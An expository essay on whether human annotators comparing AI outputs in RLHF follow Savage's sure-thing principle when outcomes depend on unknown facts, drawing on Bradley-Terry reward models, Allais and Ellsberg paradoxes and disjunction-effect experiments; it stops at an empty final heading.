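# Consistency of human preference judgements about AI outputs under uncertain consequences

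## Judging AI answers before their consequences are known

AI companies train their systems partly on human opinion. A person reads two answers from a language model (a program that generates text) to the same request and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of such picks to adjust the model. These picks are preference feedback, and anyone who gives them, whether a paid rater or an ordinary user, is an annotator.

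Annotators usually have to choose between two AI answers before anyone knows how either would turn out. Under the sure-thing principle, a rule from decision theory, someone who would pick answer A whichever way an unknown fact turned out should also pick A without knowing the fact. People sometimes break this rule in experiments with gambles and games. No published experiment seems to have fully tested whether people follow it when comparing AI outputs.

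A user might ask for a script to move a shop's customer records into a new table, but not say whether the shop runs the older or newer version of its database software. Script A makes all its changes as a single unit, so if any step fails, the database undoes everything. Script B moves the records in batches, saving each batch and printing a progress message after it. Both scripts handle some of the records with a command that only the newer version supports. On the newer version both work, A in a minute and B in an hour. On the older version both stop partway, and A leaves the data as it was while B leaves half the records in each table.

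An annotator who knows which version the shop runs picks A in either case, because A is faster on the newer version and fails cleanly on the older one. The annotator looking at the request doesn't know which version the shop runs.

### From a comparison to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that human comparisons of short video clips could train a system on complex tasks. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. For each pair, they marked one clip as better, called the two equally good, or said they could not compare them. They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

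OpenAI then applied the approach to a wide range of written requests. The paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), sets out three steps:

1. Contractors, about 40 in all, write examples of good answers, and the researchers train a language model to imitate them.
2. Contractors rank between four and nine outputs for the same request. Each ranking yields a comparison for every pair, so nine outputs give 36. On these comparisons the researchers train a reward model, which gives any output a single number as its score.
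3. The language model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards outputs that score well.

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The way preferences are collected varies. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert shows ChatGPT users choosing between two answers side by side, early Claude annotators using an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, and products that ask only for a thumbs up or down. He reports that in practice almost everyone reduces graded comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic still lists "preference selection" among the tasks for which it engages crowd workers.

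The step from picks to scores needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $A$ and $B$ are the two outputs, and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers $A$ to $B$. The score of an output is $r$, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, two points about 88% and three points about 95%. $A$'s score minus $B$'s is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator picks $A$. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

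Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the penalty for each pick as $\log(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the chosen output's score minus the rejected one's. If the chosen output leads by two points, the penalty is about 0.13; if it trails by two points, the penalty is about 2.13. Adding the same amount to every score for a request changes no probability, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

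Small errors in the scores can greatly change which outputs are produced later. In the idealised version of the third step that Halpern and colleagues analyse, scoring $d$ points higher than another output multiplies an output's odds of being produced instead of the other by $e^{\beta d}$, where $\beta$ sets how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. With $\beta$ at 5, a half-point lead multiplies the odds by about 12.

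### States, outcomes and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines three terms that decision theorists use to describe a choice like the annotator's. A state is a fact outside the chooser's control that affects how the choice turns out, here the database version. An outcome is what results from an option in a given state. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and most contemporary theorists take it to measure how strongly the chooser prefers that outcome. The table gives the outcomes for the two scripts, with illustrative utilities in brackets.

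| | Newer version | Older version |
|---|---|---|
| Script A | Finishes in a minute (10) | Stops, data unchanged (4) |
| Script B | Finishes in an hour (7) | Stops, records split between two tables (0) |

An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the two versions are equally likely, Script A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and Script B has 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5. Under expected utility theory, the annotator should pick A because its expected utility is higher.

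Most choices under uncertainty are harder to settle than this one, because knowing how someone ranks the outcomes is not enough to determine what they should do. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose that staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected value of 5, compared with 4 for leaving it at home. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected value, 4.4 compared with 4.

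With the two scripts, however, the annotator can tell that Script A is better without knowing anything about $p$, the probability of the newer version. Script A's expected utility is $4 + 6p$ and Script B's is $7p$, so A leads by $4 - p$, which is never less than 3.

The statistician Leonard Savage made this a principle in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He imagined a businessman who is considering buying a property and thinks the next presidential election is relevant. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. He should therefore buy now, without waiting for the result or estimating either candidate's chances. Savage knew of hardly any other decision rule that people accept so readily, though he granted that it settles decisions all too rarely. The rule also requires that the purchase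 not affect who wins. The scripts meet that condition because an annotator's pick does not change the software the shop has installed.

Anyone who maximises expected utility obeys the sure-thing principle, but a person can also obey it without calculating anything, as the businessman does. The principle is therefore a modest requirement for annotators. If they would make the same choice however an unknown fact turned out, they only need to make that choice without knowing the fact.

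### Why the question arises for AI outputs

In the 2017 experiments, the contractors could see at least the immediate result of what the system did, because the clip showed it. Annotators judging written outputs often cannot. For example, they may read a script without seeing it run. Someone comparing two pieces of advice about a job offer does not know whether the firm will still exist in a year, and the better of two travel plans may depend on a strike that nobody has called yet. To address this problem, *RLHS* (2025) proposes a training method in which evaluators see simulated outcomes before they give their verdict.

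Developers can partly remedy this. Where a computer can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, they can automatically rank the correct solution above the incorrect one. For code they can run the scripts, but a test machine has one version of the database and the user may have the other. The InstructGPT contractors were told to infer what the user wanted and to skip a request if the task was very unclear. That instruction would not exclude the database request, because the task is clear and only the user's circumstances are unknown.

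The standard training method does not represent the missing circumstances separately. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) spells out the usual model, in which each output has a fixed utility for the annotator, a random disturbance shifts that utility at the moment of judgement, and the annotator picks the output whose shifted utility is higher. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, this model yields the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

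Lambert doubts that people have such scores. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, he traces the single number to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem says that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, a utility function can represent them, and choosing rationally means maximising its expected value. In his lecture, Lambert claims that "essentially none" of the conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, are sometimes circular and have many dimensions. This is a sweeping claim, and none of these objections is specific to unknown states.

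In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider it reasonable to treat RLHF data as reflecting genuine preferences when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer plausibly meet these conditions. For example, a script with a fatal typing error is the worse answer on every version of the database. Treating the data this way is doubtful when an annotator has to think through what each answer would lead to.

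### Noise, false belief and inconsistency

Suppose an annotator picks Script B. At least three different things may have gone wrong, and they call for different remedies.

The pick may be noise, as when an annotator who favours A reads in haste or clicks the wrong button. Some noise remains even when annotators are careful. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, reports significant disagreement between labelers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any pick at 95% however large the difference in scores. This kind of noise is about as common whether or not the annotator knows the database version, and collecting more picks averages it out.

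A false belief has a different effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If Script B opens with the comment "works on all versions" and the annotator believes it, the annotator will expect B to finish the job on the older version too, and will value that outcome at 7 instead of the 0 in the table. A is still better on the newer version, by 10 to 7, but B now looks better on the older one, by 7 to 4. An annotator who thinks the older version is more likely than not will pick B, reasoning correctly from a false premise. Adding annotators does not help, because those who read the same comment will tend to make the same mistake. They will also agree with one another, so a high rate of agreement does not rule out this error. The InstructGPT contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, but how many of their shared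 verdicts rested on shared errors cannot be determined from that figure.

An annotator can be inconsistent across states without making a slip or getting the facts wrong. This annotator reads carefully and knows everything in the table. They pick A for its speed when told that the shop runs the newer version, and A for its clean failure when told that it runs the older one. When they aren't told the version, they reliably pick B, perhaps because its batches and progress messages seem prudent when the version is unknown. No probability for the newer version can justify picking B, because A is better in both columns and therefore has the better weighted average at any probability. Further picks from the same person would only confirm the inconsistency.

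Inconsistency across states also differs from the departures from the Bradley-Terry model that researchers discuss most. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) names two of these, cyclic preferences and disagreement between annotators. A cycle requires at least three outputs and disagreement requires at least two annotators, but inconsistency across states can arise with one annotator and two outputs.

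The usual vocabulary does not clearly separate noise from inconsistency. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute the popularity of the Bradley-Terry model to people being "noisy and/or inconsistent" in their feedback. The model has to account for both with one formula. Ghafouri and colleagues object that such models do not separate a weak but real preference from variation with the wording of a question or the order of the answers.

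The training data do not distinguish the hasty, misled and inconsistent annotators either, because all three produce the same entry, which records the request, B as chosen and A as rejected. Asking each of them again with the version stated would help, but one round of questions would not prove that an annotator is inconsistent. An annotator who always favours A but picks B by mistake one time in ten will, about 8% of the time, choose A for the newer version, A for the older version and B when the version is unknown.

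## What the sure-thing principle requires of a comparison

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with a story about a businessman, then replaced the principle in his theory with a postulate about choices alone. The postulate covers more cases than the story does and has drawn more objections.

### Outputs as acts

In Savage's theory, people choose between acts. An act assigns to each state of the world the outcome that would follow if the person chose that act and that state held. An AI output is an act in this sense whenever its quality depends on something unknown. An annotator who chooses an output is therefore choosing a set of outcomes, one for each state.

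Suppose the shop next asks for a script to back up its customer records, again without saying which version of the database software it runs. The model offers two new scripts, which have these illustrative utilities.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Script A | 8 | 5 |
| Script B | 6 | 4 |

As with the earlier pair of scripts, A is better on both versions, so it has the higher expected utility whatever the probability of each version. If the versions are equally likely, A's expected utility is 6.5 and the alternative's is 5.

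The annotator should compare the scripts one column at a time, because the shop has the same software version whichever script it runs. Script A is worth less on the newer version (5) than script B is on the older one (6), but that difference is irrelevant to the choice between them.

### From Savage's postulate to a case-by-case rule

Savage did not make the businessman's reasoning a postulate because it refers to what a person knows, and his theory had no term for knowledge. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, explain, he wanted to build the theory on preferences that choices could reveal, at least in principle. His second postulate, P2, therefore mentions only preferences between acts. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, write it like this:

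$$f_E h \succsim g_E h \iff f_E h' \succsim g_E h'$$

This must hold for all acts $f$, $g$, $h$ and $h'$ and for every event $E$. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the shop runs the newer version. The act $f_E h$ has the outcomes of $f$ if $E$ occurs and the outcomes of $h$ if it does not. The symbol $\succsim$ means that the person likes the first act at least as much as the second. Outside $E$, both acts on the left have the outcomes of $h$, and both acts on the right have the outcomes of $h'$. P2 therefore requires that changing the outcomes two acts share does not change which one the person prefers.

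For example, two scripts might both refuse to run on the older version and differ only on the newer one, where an annotator prefers the first. The developer then rewrites both so that they make a perfect backup on the older version. The annotator should still prefer the first.

Under the case-by-case rule, which is closer to the businessman's reasoning, someone who likes A at least as much as B both if $E$ occurs and if it does not should like A at least as much as B overall. The rule follows from P2 in two steps, using an imaginary Script H that performs like A on the older version (worth 8) and like B on the newer one (worth 4).

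1. A and H differ only on the newer version, where the annotator prefers A. They should therefore prefer A to H.
2. H and B differ only on the older version, where H performs like A and the annotator prefers it. They should therefore prefer H to B.

An annotator who prefers A to H and H to B should prefer A to B. This inference needs transitivity, which is part of Savage's first postulate, P1. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that the converse also holds, so anyone who satisfies P1 obeys P2 exactly when they obey the case-by-case rule.

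The rule also follows from expected utility. Let $p$ be the probability of $E$, and let $U(A \mid E)$ be the expected utility of A if $E$ occurs. Then

$$U(A) = p\,U(A \mid E) + (1-p)\,U(A \mid \text{not } E)$$

$$U(B) = p\,U(B \mid E) + (1-p)\,U(B \mid \text{not } E)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$U(A) - U(B) = p\,[U(A \mid E) - U(B \mid E)] + (1-p)\,[U(A \mid \text{not } E) - U(B \mid \text{not } E)]$$

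If A is better in both cases, both brackets are positive. Their weighted average is therefore positive, so A has the higher expected utility whatever the value of $p$.

In the backup example, the version settles the outcome completely. Real comparisons are rarely like this. An annotator who knows the version may still not know how many records the shop has or whether its disk is nearly full. Baccelli and Hartmann treat these as two kinds of case-by-case reasoning. When no uncertainty remains within each case, state-wise dominance is enough to settle the choice. Under this rule, people should not prefer an option whose outcome is worse in every state. The reasoning relies on P2 when some uncertainty remains within a case. Baccelli and Hartmann report a widespread view that state-wise dominance is close to uncontroversial, while P2 is the most contentious requirement of rational choice under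 uncertainty.

### When the answer changes the state

Both lines of the expected-utility derivation use the same $p$, which is valid only if choosing A instead of B does not change the probability of the event.

Suppose a user asks whether they can deduct an expense from their taxes, and the unknown fact is whether they will check the answer against the official rules. Answer A is worth 10 if the user checks and 2 if they don't. Answer B is worth 8 and 0. A is better by 2 points either way. But A sounds so confident that only 20% of users who read it go on to check, whereas B ends with a link to the rules and leads 90% to check. The expected utilities are then

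$$U(A) = 0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.6$$

$$U(B) = 0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 0 = 7.2$$

An annotator would prefer A if they knew the user had checked, and also if they knew the user had not. But preferring B before the user has decided whether to check is correct and does not violate the sure-thing principle.

Richard Jeffrey made the same point about Savage's businessman in *The Sure Thing Principle* (1982). He made the election a mayoral one and supposed that buying the property would improve the Democratic candidate's chances. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, adds that the businessman might think the Democrat would be a disaster for the city. Buying could then be a terrible deal before the election but a good one afterward, whoever had won.

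Jeffrey's remedy was to apply the principle only where states are independent of acts. Pearl considers this too strict, because it also excludes cases in which the two are merely correlated. Careful users, for instance, might both prefer long answers and check what they read. Chat records would then show more checking after long answers even if the length of an answer never caused anyone to check. In Pearl's version the principle still applies here, because it requires only that

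$$P(E \mid do(A)) = P(E \mid do(B))$$

where $do(A)$ means that someone deliberately chooses A, as opposed to an observer finding that A was chosen. *The Sure Thing* likewise derives the principle in causal settings from coherence and a condition of causal independence.

A guessing game that the mathematician Colin Blyth published in 1972 shows how easily a breach of this condition can go unnoticed. A player bets a dollar that a person drawn from a dataset has recovered from an illness, say, and chooses whether to draw from the treated or the untreated. The untreated can recover more often among men and also among women, while the treated recover more often overall, because the two groups contain different proportions of men. A player who knew the person's sex would always bet on the untreated, yet without that knowledge the better bet is on the treated. The choice of group affects the chance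 of drawing a man, so the game is not a counterexample to Pearl's version. Blyth told Pearl that Savage was at first concerned about the game but later denied that it was a counterexample to his principle. Pearl thinks it was a counterexample to the principle as Savage had worded it.

The sure-thing principle applies to a comparison of AI outputs only if the choice of answer doesn't affect the uncertain fact. Facts that are already fixed when the user reads the answer, such as the database version, meet this condition. What the user does afterwards may not, because an answer can influence whether its reader checks it, follows it or asks a further question. A three-condition test asks for the same comparison with a fact known to be one thing, known to be the other, and unknown. Its results would be misleading if the answers could influence that fact.

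### The Allais and Ellsberg choices

The best-known challenge to P2 dates from May 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to choose between some hypothetical gambles during a lunch break at a conference in Paris. Dietrich and colleagues give the amounts in dollars, as Savage later reported them. The gambles below use a lottery of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
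|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He expected many of his readers to do the same. Gamble 1 guarantees a large fortune, and a chance at a very large one does not seem worth even a small risk of ending up with nothing. Gambles 3 and 4 offer nearly equal chances of winning, so the one with the bigger prize looks better.

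These choices break P2. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both gambles, $500,000 in the first pair and nothing in the second. On tickets 1 to 11, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 2, so someone who prefers 1 to 2 should prefer 3 to 4.

No assignment of utilities can produce this pattern of preferences. Let the utility of $0 be zero, that of $500,000 be $u$, and that of $2,500,000 be $v$. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means $u > 0.10v + 0.89u$, or $0.11u > 0.10v$. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means the reverse, $0.10v > 0.11u$.

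Allais's gambles have known probabilities, but the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg found a different pattern of violations of the sure-thing principle when probabilities are unknown. In one version of his problem, described by the economics teaching site EconPort, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and a correct bet on the colour of the next ball drawn pays $100.

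| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer Bet I to Bet II, and Bet IV to Bet III. They know that Bet I wins with 30 of the 90 balls and Bet IV with 60, whereas the number of winning balls for the other two bets could fall anywhere within a wide range. But the yellow column is the same for both bets in each pair, and covering it turns III into I and IV into II. Preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than black, and preferring IV to III implies the opposite.

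*The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle* reports an experiment in which people could learn about the odds but violated Savage's theory no less often. Lack of information about the odds may therefore not fully explain these violations.

Neither pattern involves picking an option that is worse in every state. Gamble 2 pays more than Gamble 1 on tickets 2 to 11 and less on ticket 1, and Bet II beats Bet I if the ball is black. So neither Allais's nor Ellsberg's examples illustrate the choice of the annotator who picks Script B for the backup.

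### Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives

The sure-thing principle is easily confused with transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers output A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so cyclic preferences violate it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as it applies to one person's choices, requires that adding a third output C does not reverse a preference between A and B. Both rules concern choices among different sets of outputs, whereas the sure-thing principle concerns choices between the same two outputs under different information.

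A ranking of nine outputs, like those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, cannot contain a cycle, but the annotator may still have ranked B above A only because they did not know the database version.

The rules are logically distinct, but they interact. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) reports an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow in which a person has to give up one or the other. The example has four bets, each of which wins in two of four states.

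| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet I | Win | Win | Lose | Lose |
| Bet II | Win | Lose | Win | Lose |
| Bet III | Lose | Win | Lose | Win |
| Bet IV | Lose | Lose | Win | Win |

Suppose someone is indifferent between I and IV, and between II and III, but prefers I to II. I and II differ only in states 2 and 3, where III matches I and IV matches II, so by P2 the person should prefer III to IV. But because they prefer I to II, and rank IV equal to I and III equal to II, transitivity requires them to prefer IV to III. Either choice therefore violates P2 or transitivity. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the Allais–Savage debate could be recast as one about transitivity and the idea that only the probabilities of the outcomes should matter.

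### Whether a breach is a mistake

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage reconsidered his lunchtime answers by laying the gambles out as a lottery. He noticed that his choice made no difference if the ticket drawn was numbered 12 to 100, so he asked himself whether he would rather have $500,000 for certain or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000 if it was numbered 1 to 11. He wanted the certain sum, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though his first answers still appealed to him intuitively.

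Allais thought the original choices were reasonable, because the value of one part of a gamble can depend on the rest. Someone who chooses Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a guaranteed $500,000. Ticket 1 also loses in Gamble 4, but there it is one of 90 losing tickets, and the person had no guaranteed prize to give up.

A defender of P2 can reply that the regret is part of the outcome. Ticket 1 then has a worse outcome under Gamble 2 than under Gamble 4, so the table above is wrong and the choices don't violate P2. But the same reasoning could excuse almost any choice. An annotator who picks Script B only when the version is unknown could say that its progress messages are reassuring in that situation, and the utilities could be changed to match. P2 constrains choices only if the outcomes are described before the person chooses.

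Ellsberg defended the people who broke the rule in his examples. He argued that many otherwise reasonable people "neither wish nor tend to conform" to Savage's postulates in such cases, even on reflection. If he is right, a breach may not be a mistake that more careful thought would correct.

Dietrich and colleagues quote a test from the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa that could settle such disputes. Behaviour is rational for a person if they do not wish to change it when shown an analysis of it. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had already run a test of this kind in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, then showed Allais's argument to those who had obeyed the principle and Savage's to those who had broken it, and asked everyone to choose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern, but the sample was small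 and the choices were hypothetical.

In a replication published in 2023, economists had 147 participants make 32 choices between lotteries for real money. The participants met online through the University of Osnabrück. A computer drew one of these choices at random to determine their pay, which averaged about €13. In the two problems that tested the sure-thing principle, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever lottery a person chose. After 30 choices, including these two, participants saw their answers to both problems again with the argument for the opposite position, and then repeated both choices.

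| First choices | Argument read | Obeyed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the principle (87) | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
| Broke the principle (60) | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

The total number of breaches hardly changed, going from 60 to 61, but they shifted towards Allais's pattern. At first they were split fairly evenly between that pattern and its reverse, in which a person takes the riskier lottery in the first problem and the safer one in the second. Afterwards, 50 people followed Allais's pattern and 11 the reverse. More people moved from obeying the principle to Allais's pattern (31) than from Allais's pattern to obeying the principle (16).

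Of the people who read Savage's argument, 53% switched to his position, while 36% of those who read Allais's argument switched to his. If people had switched simply to please the experimenters, both arguments should have moved them about equally. In a separate experiment at Osnabrück, people were about as likely to switch when they read both arguments as when they read only the opposing one.

The economists conclude that, as Allais argued, breaking the principle can be reasonable, but their data support a narrower claim. Only 17 of the 147 people followed Allais's pattern both times, while 54 obeyed the principle both times, and the experiment used a single pair of problems. Some who persisted may also have misunderstood the argument they read. The results for the reverse pattern are more revealing, because nobody has proposed a good argument for it and many of the people who had chosen it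 gave it up after reading Savage's argument.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck obtained results more favourable to Savage in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% selected the sure-thing principle. Three-quarters of those people then broke it. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34% of them changed their choices and 16% gave up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that breaches are mostly mistakes. However, their participants endorsed an abstract rule, whereas those at Osnabrück read arguments about choices they had just made, and neither group judged AI outputs.

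Whether an annotator can defend violating the sure-thing principle depends largely on how completely the known facts settle the outcome. Someone who picks the backup script that is worse on both versions cannot use the defence Allais gave, because each of Allais's gambles was better than its alternative in at least one state. If either script might still fail once the version is known, a preference for certainty could lead the annotator to violate the principle and stand by that choice after reading both arguments.

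Even when a breach is a mistake, the choices alone do not show which of them is wrong. Dietrich and colleagues give the example of a person who chooses $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$. At least one of these choices has to change, but the cycle does not show which. The same is true of an annotator who picks A for the older version, A for the newer version and B when the version is unknown. The annotator may have misjudged the uncertain case, or may have had a good reason for picking B, such as a risk of data loss, and overlooked it when told the version. Savage could work out which of his own preferences to revise, but a developer with only the three picks cannot do this for the annotator.

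## How a violation is detected

Researchers use the three-condition test to find out whether someone breaks the sure-thing principle. For the two scripts that move a shop's customer records, a researcher would ask an annotator to choose between A and B three times:

1. The annotator knows that the shop runs the newer version of its database software.
2. The annotator knows that the shop runs the older version.
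3. The annotator knows only that the shop runs one of the two.

The request, the scripts and the description of what each script does stay the same across all three questions. Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight possible sets of answers. Listed in the order newer, older, unknown, the sets AAB and BBA violate the principle, while AAA and BBB obey it. ABA, ABB, BAA and BAB are also compatible with it, because someone whose choice depends on the version may reasonably pick either script when the version is unknown.

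The researcher doesn't need to know which script is better, because the test compares an annotator's answers only with each other. It could therefore cover career advice or travel plans, where perhaps nobody knows the right answer.

Many such experiments follow a design that Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir published in 1992. Participants imagine that they have just taken a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and decide whether to take it again. In one condition they know that they won the first time, in another they know that they lost, and in the third they don't know the result. In *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos told participants in the third condition that they had tossed the coin but would not know whether they had won or lost until they made their next decision. They mentioned both outcomes because vaguer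 wording might bring something else to mind.

### One group or three

A researcher can put all three questions to the same people (a within-person design) or put each question to a separate group (a between-group design).

Only the within-person design shows each person's full set of answers, but earlier answers can influence later ones. An annotator who has just picked A for the newer version and A for the older one may notice that the version doesn't change their choice and so pick A in the unknown case too. Tversky and Shafir tried to limit this by leaving a week between the first two questions and ten days before the third. But they always asked about the unknown case last, so any effect of the order would have been the same for everyone. Broekaert and his coauthors randomly chose which participants saw the unknown cases first, and the order affected the answers.

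In a between-group design, nobody has an earlier answer to remember. But the researcher learns only the share of people who chose A in each of the three conditions, and must infer from these shares whether anyone broke the principle.

### Why a lower share is not enough

Even if no one violates the sure-thing principle, fewer people may choose an option when the state is unknown than when they know it, whichever state it is. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024) show this with a simple population in *The Disjunction Effect Does Not Violate the Law of Total Probability*. The table gives the share of each type who would take the second gamble.

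| | Knows of a win | Knows of a loss | Does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (half the population) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 2 (half the population) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The share who take the second gamble falls from a half to zero, but nobody violates the principle, because nobody makes the same choice after a win as after a loss. Both types could even be maximising expected utility. For example, a type 1 person might value taking the second gamble 1 point more than declining it after a win, but 2 points less after a loss. If a win and a loss are equally likely, declining is worth half a point more on average. The same holds for type 2 with the outcomes swapped.

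Many researchers have gone further and claimed that results like these violate the law of total probability. With $G$ for taking the second gamble, $W$ for having won the first and $L$ for having lost it, the law is

$$P(G) = P(W)\,P(G \mid W) + P(L)\,P(G \mid L)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average, so $P(G)$ must lie between $P(G \mid W)$ and $P(G \mid L)$. The formula fails when the three shares from the table are used as these probabilities, because $P(G)$ is 0 while the other two are both 0.5. Some researchers have taken such failures as a reason to model human choice with the mathematics of quantum theory.

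According to Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, the mistake is putting those shares into one formula. $P(G \mid W)$ is the probability that someone takes the second gamble given that they won the first, whether or not they know it. When nobody learns the outcome, winners and losers behave alike. In the example none of them gambles again, so the law correctly gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0. When everyone learns the outcome, half of the winners and half of the losers gamble again, and the law correctly gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Telling people the outcome changes what they do, so the two situations have different probability distributions, and the law applies within each separately. Pearl's version of the sure-thing principle relies on a similar distinction between observing a fact and intervening to change a situation.

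Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, accept this argument if $W$ and $L$ stand for what actually happened. They point out that some researchers instead use such symbols for what a participant expects. On that reading, the usual calculation assumes that every participant who isn't told the outcome is certain of one or the other. They drop this assumption and allow participants any degree of confidence in either outcome. Their model obeys the law of total probability and can reproduce any three shares strictly between 0 and 1. It therefore removes the supposed conflict with probability theory, but because it could fit any such shares, fitting the observed ones is not evidence for it.

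### The disjunction law

Three shares can still reveal a breach if they are far enough apart. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the shares choosing A in the two known states, and $x_U$ the share choosing A when the state is unknown. A share $1 - x_1$ would choose B in the first state, and a share $1 - x_2$ would choose B in the second. Even if these are entirely different people, at most $(1 - x_1) + (1 - x_2)$ of the population would choose B in at least one state. Everyone else would choose A in both, and they make up at least

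$$1 - (1 - x_1) - (1 - x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 1$$

Under the sure-thing principle, all of these people must also choose A when the state is unknown, so $x_U$ cannot be smaller than $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. The same reasoning applied to B gives an upper limit. At least $1 - x_1 - x_2$ of the population would choose B in both states, so the share choosing B in the unknown case, $1 - x_U$, cannot be smaller than that. Together the two limits form what Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call the disjunction law:

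$$x_1 + x_2 - 1 \le x_U \le x_1 + x_2$$

Suppose that 80% of one group of annotators pick Script A when told the version is the newer one, and 75% of a second group pick it when told the version is the older one. At most 20% + 25% = 45% of annotators would pick B for at least one version, so at least 55% would pick A for both. If only 50% of a third group pick A without knowing the version, at least 5% of annotators must violate the principle by answering AAB, meaning they would pick A for either known version but B when the version is unknown. The share answering AAB could be as high as 50%.

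The calculation ignores sampling error in the shares, which is reasonable only when the groups are large. With 950 annotators in each group, the 5-point gap would be only about twice its standard error. With 200 in each, it would be smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

The law can also miss breaches completely. In another of Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's examples, half the population answers AAB and the other half BBA. All three shares are 50%, so the law holds even though every person breaks the principle. No other test based only on the three shares could detect these breaches, because Gelastopoulos and Le Mens prove that whenever the shares satisfy the law, a population in which everyone obeys the principle could have produced them. The between-group results that Tversky and Shafir published in 1992, for example, comfortably satisfy the law.

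A between-group test therefore works best with a pair of outputs on which nearly all annotators agree once they know the version. If 95% of annotators pick A for each version, at least 90% must pick it when the version is unknown. If only 55% pick A for each version, the minimum is 10%, so a violation would almost certainly go unnoticed.

### How random error imitates a breach

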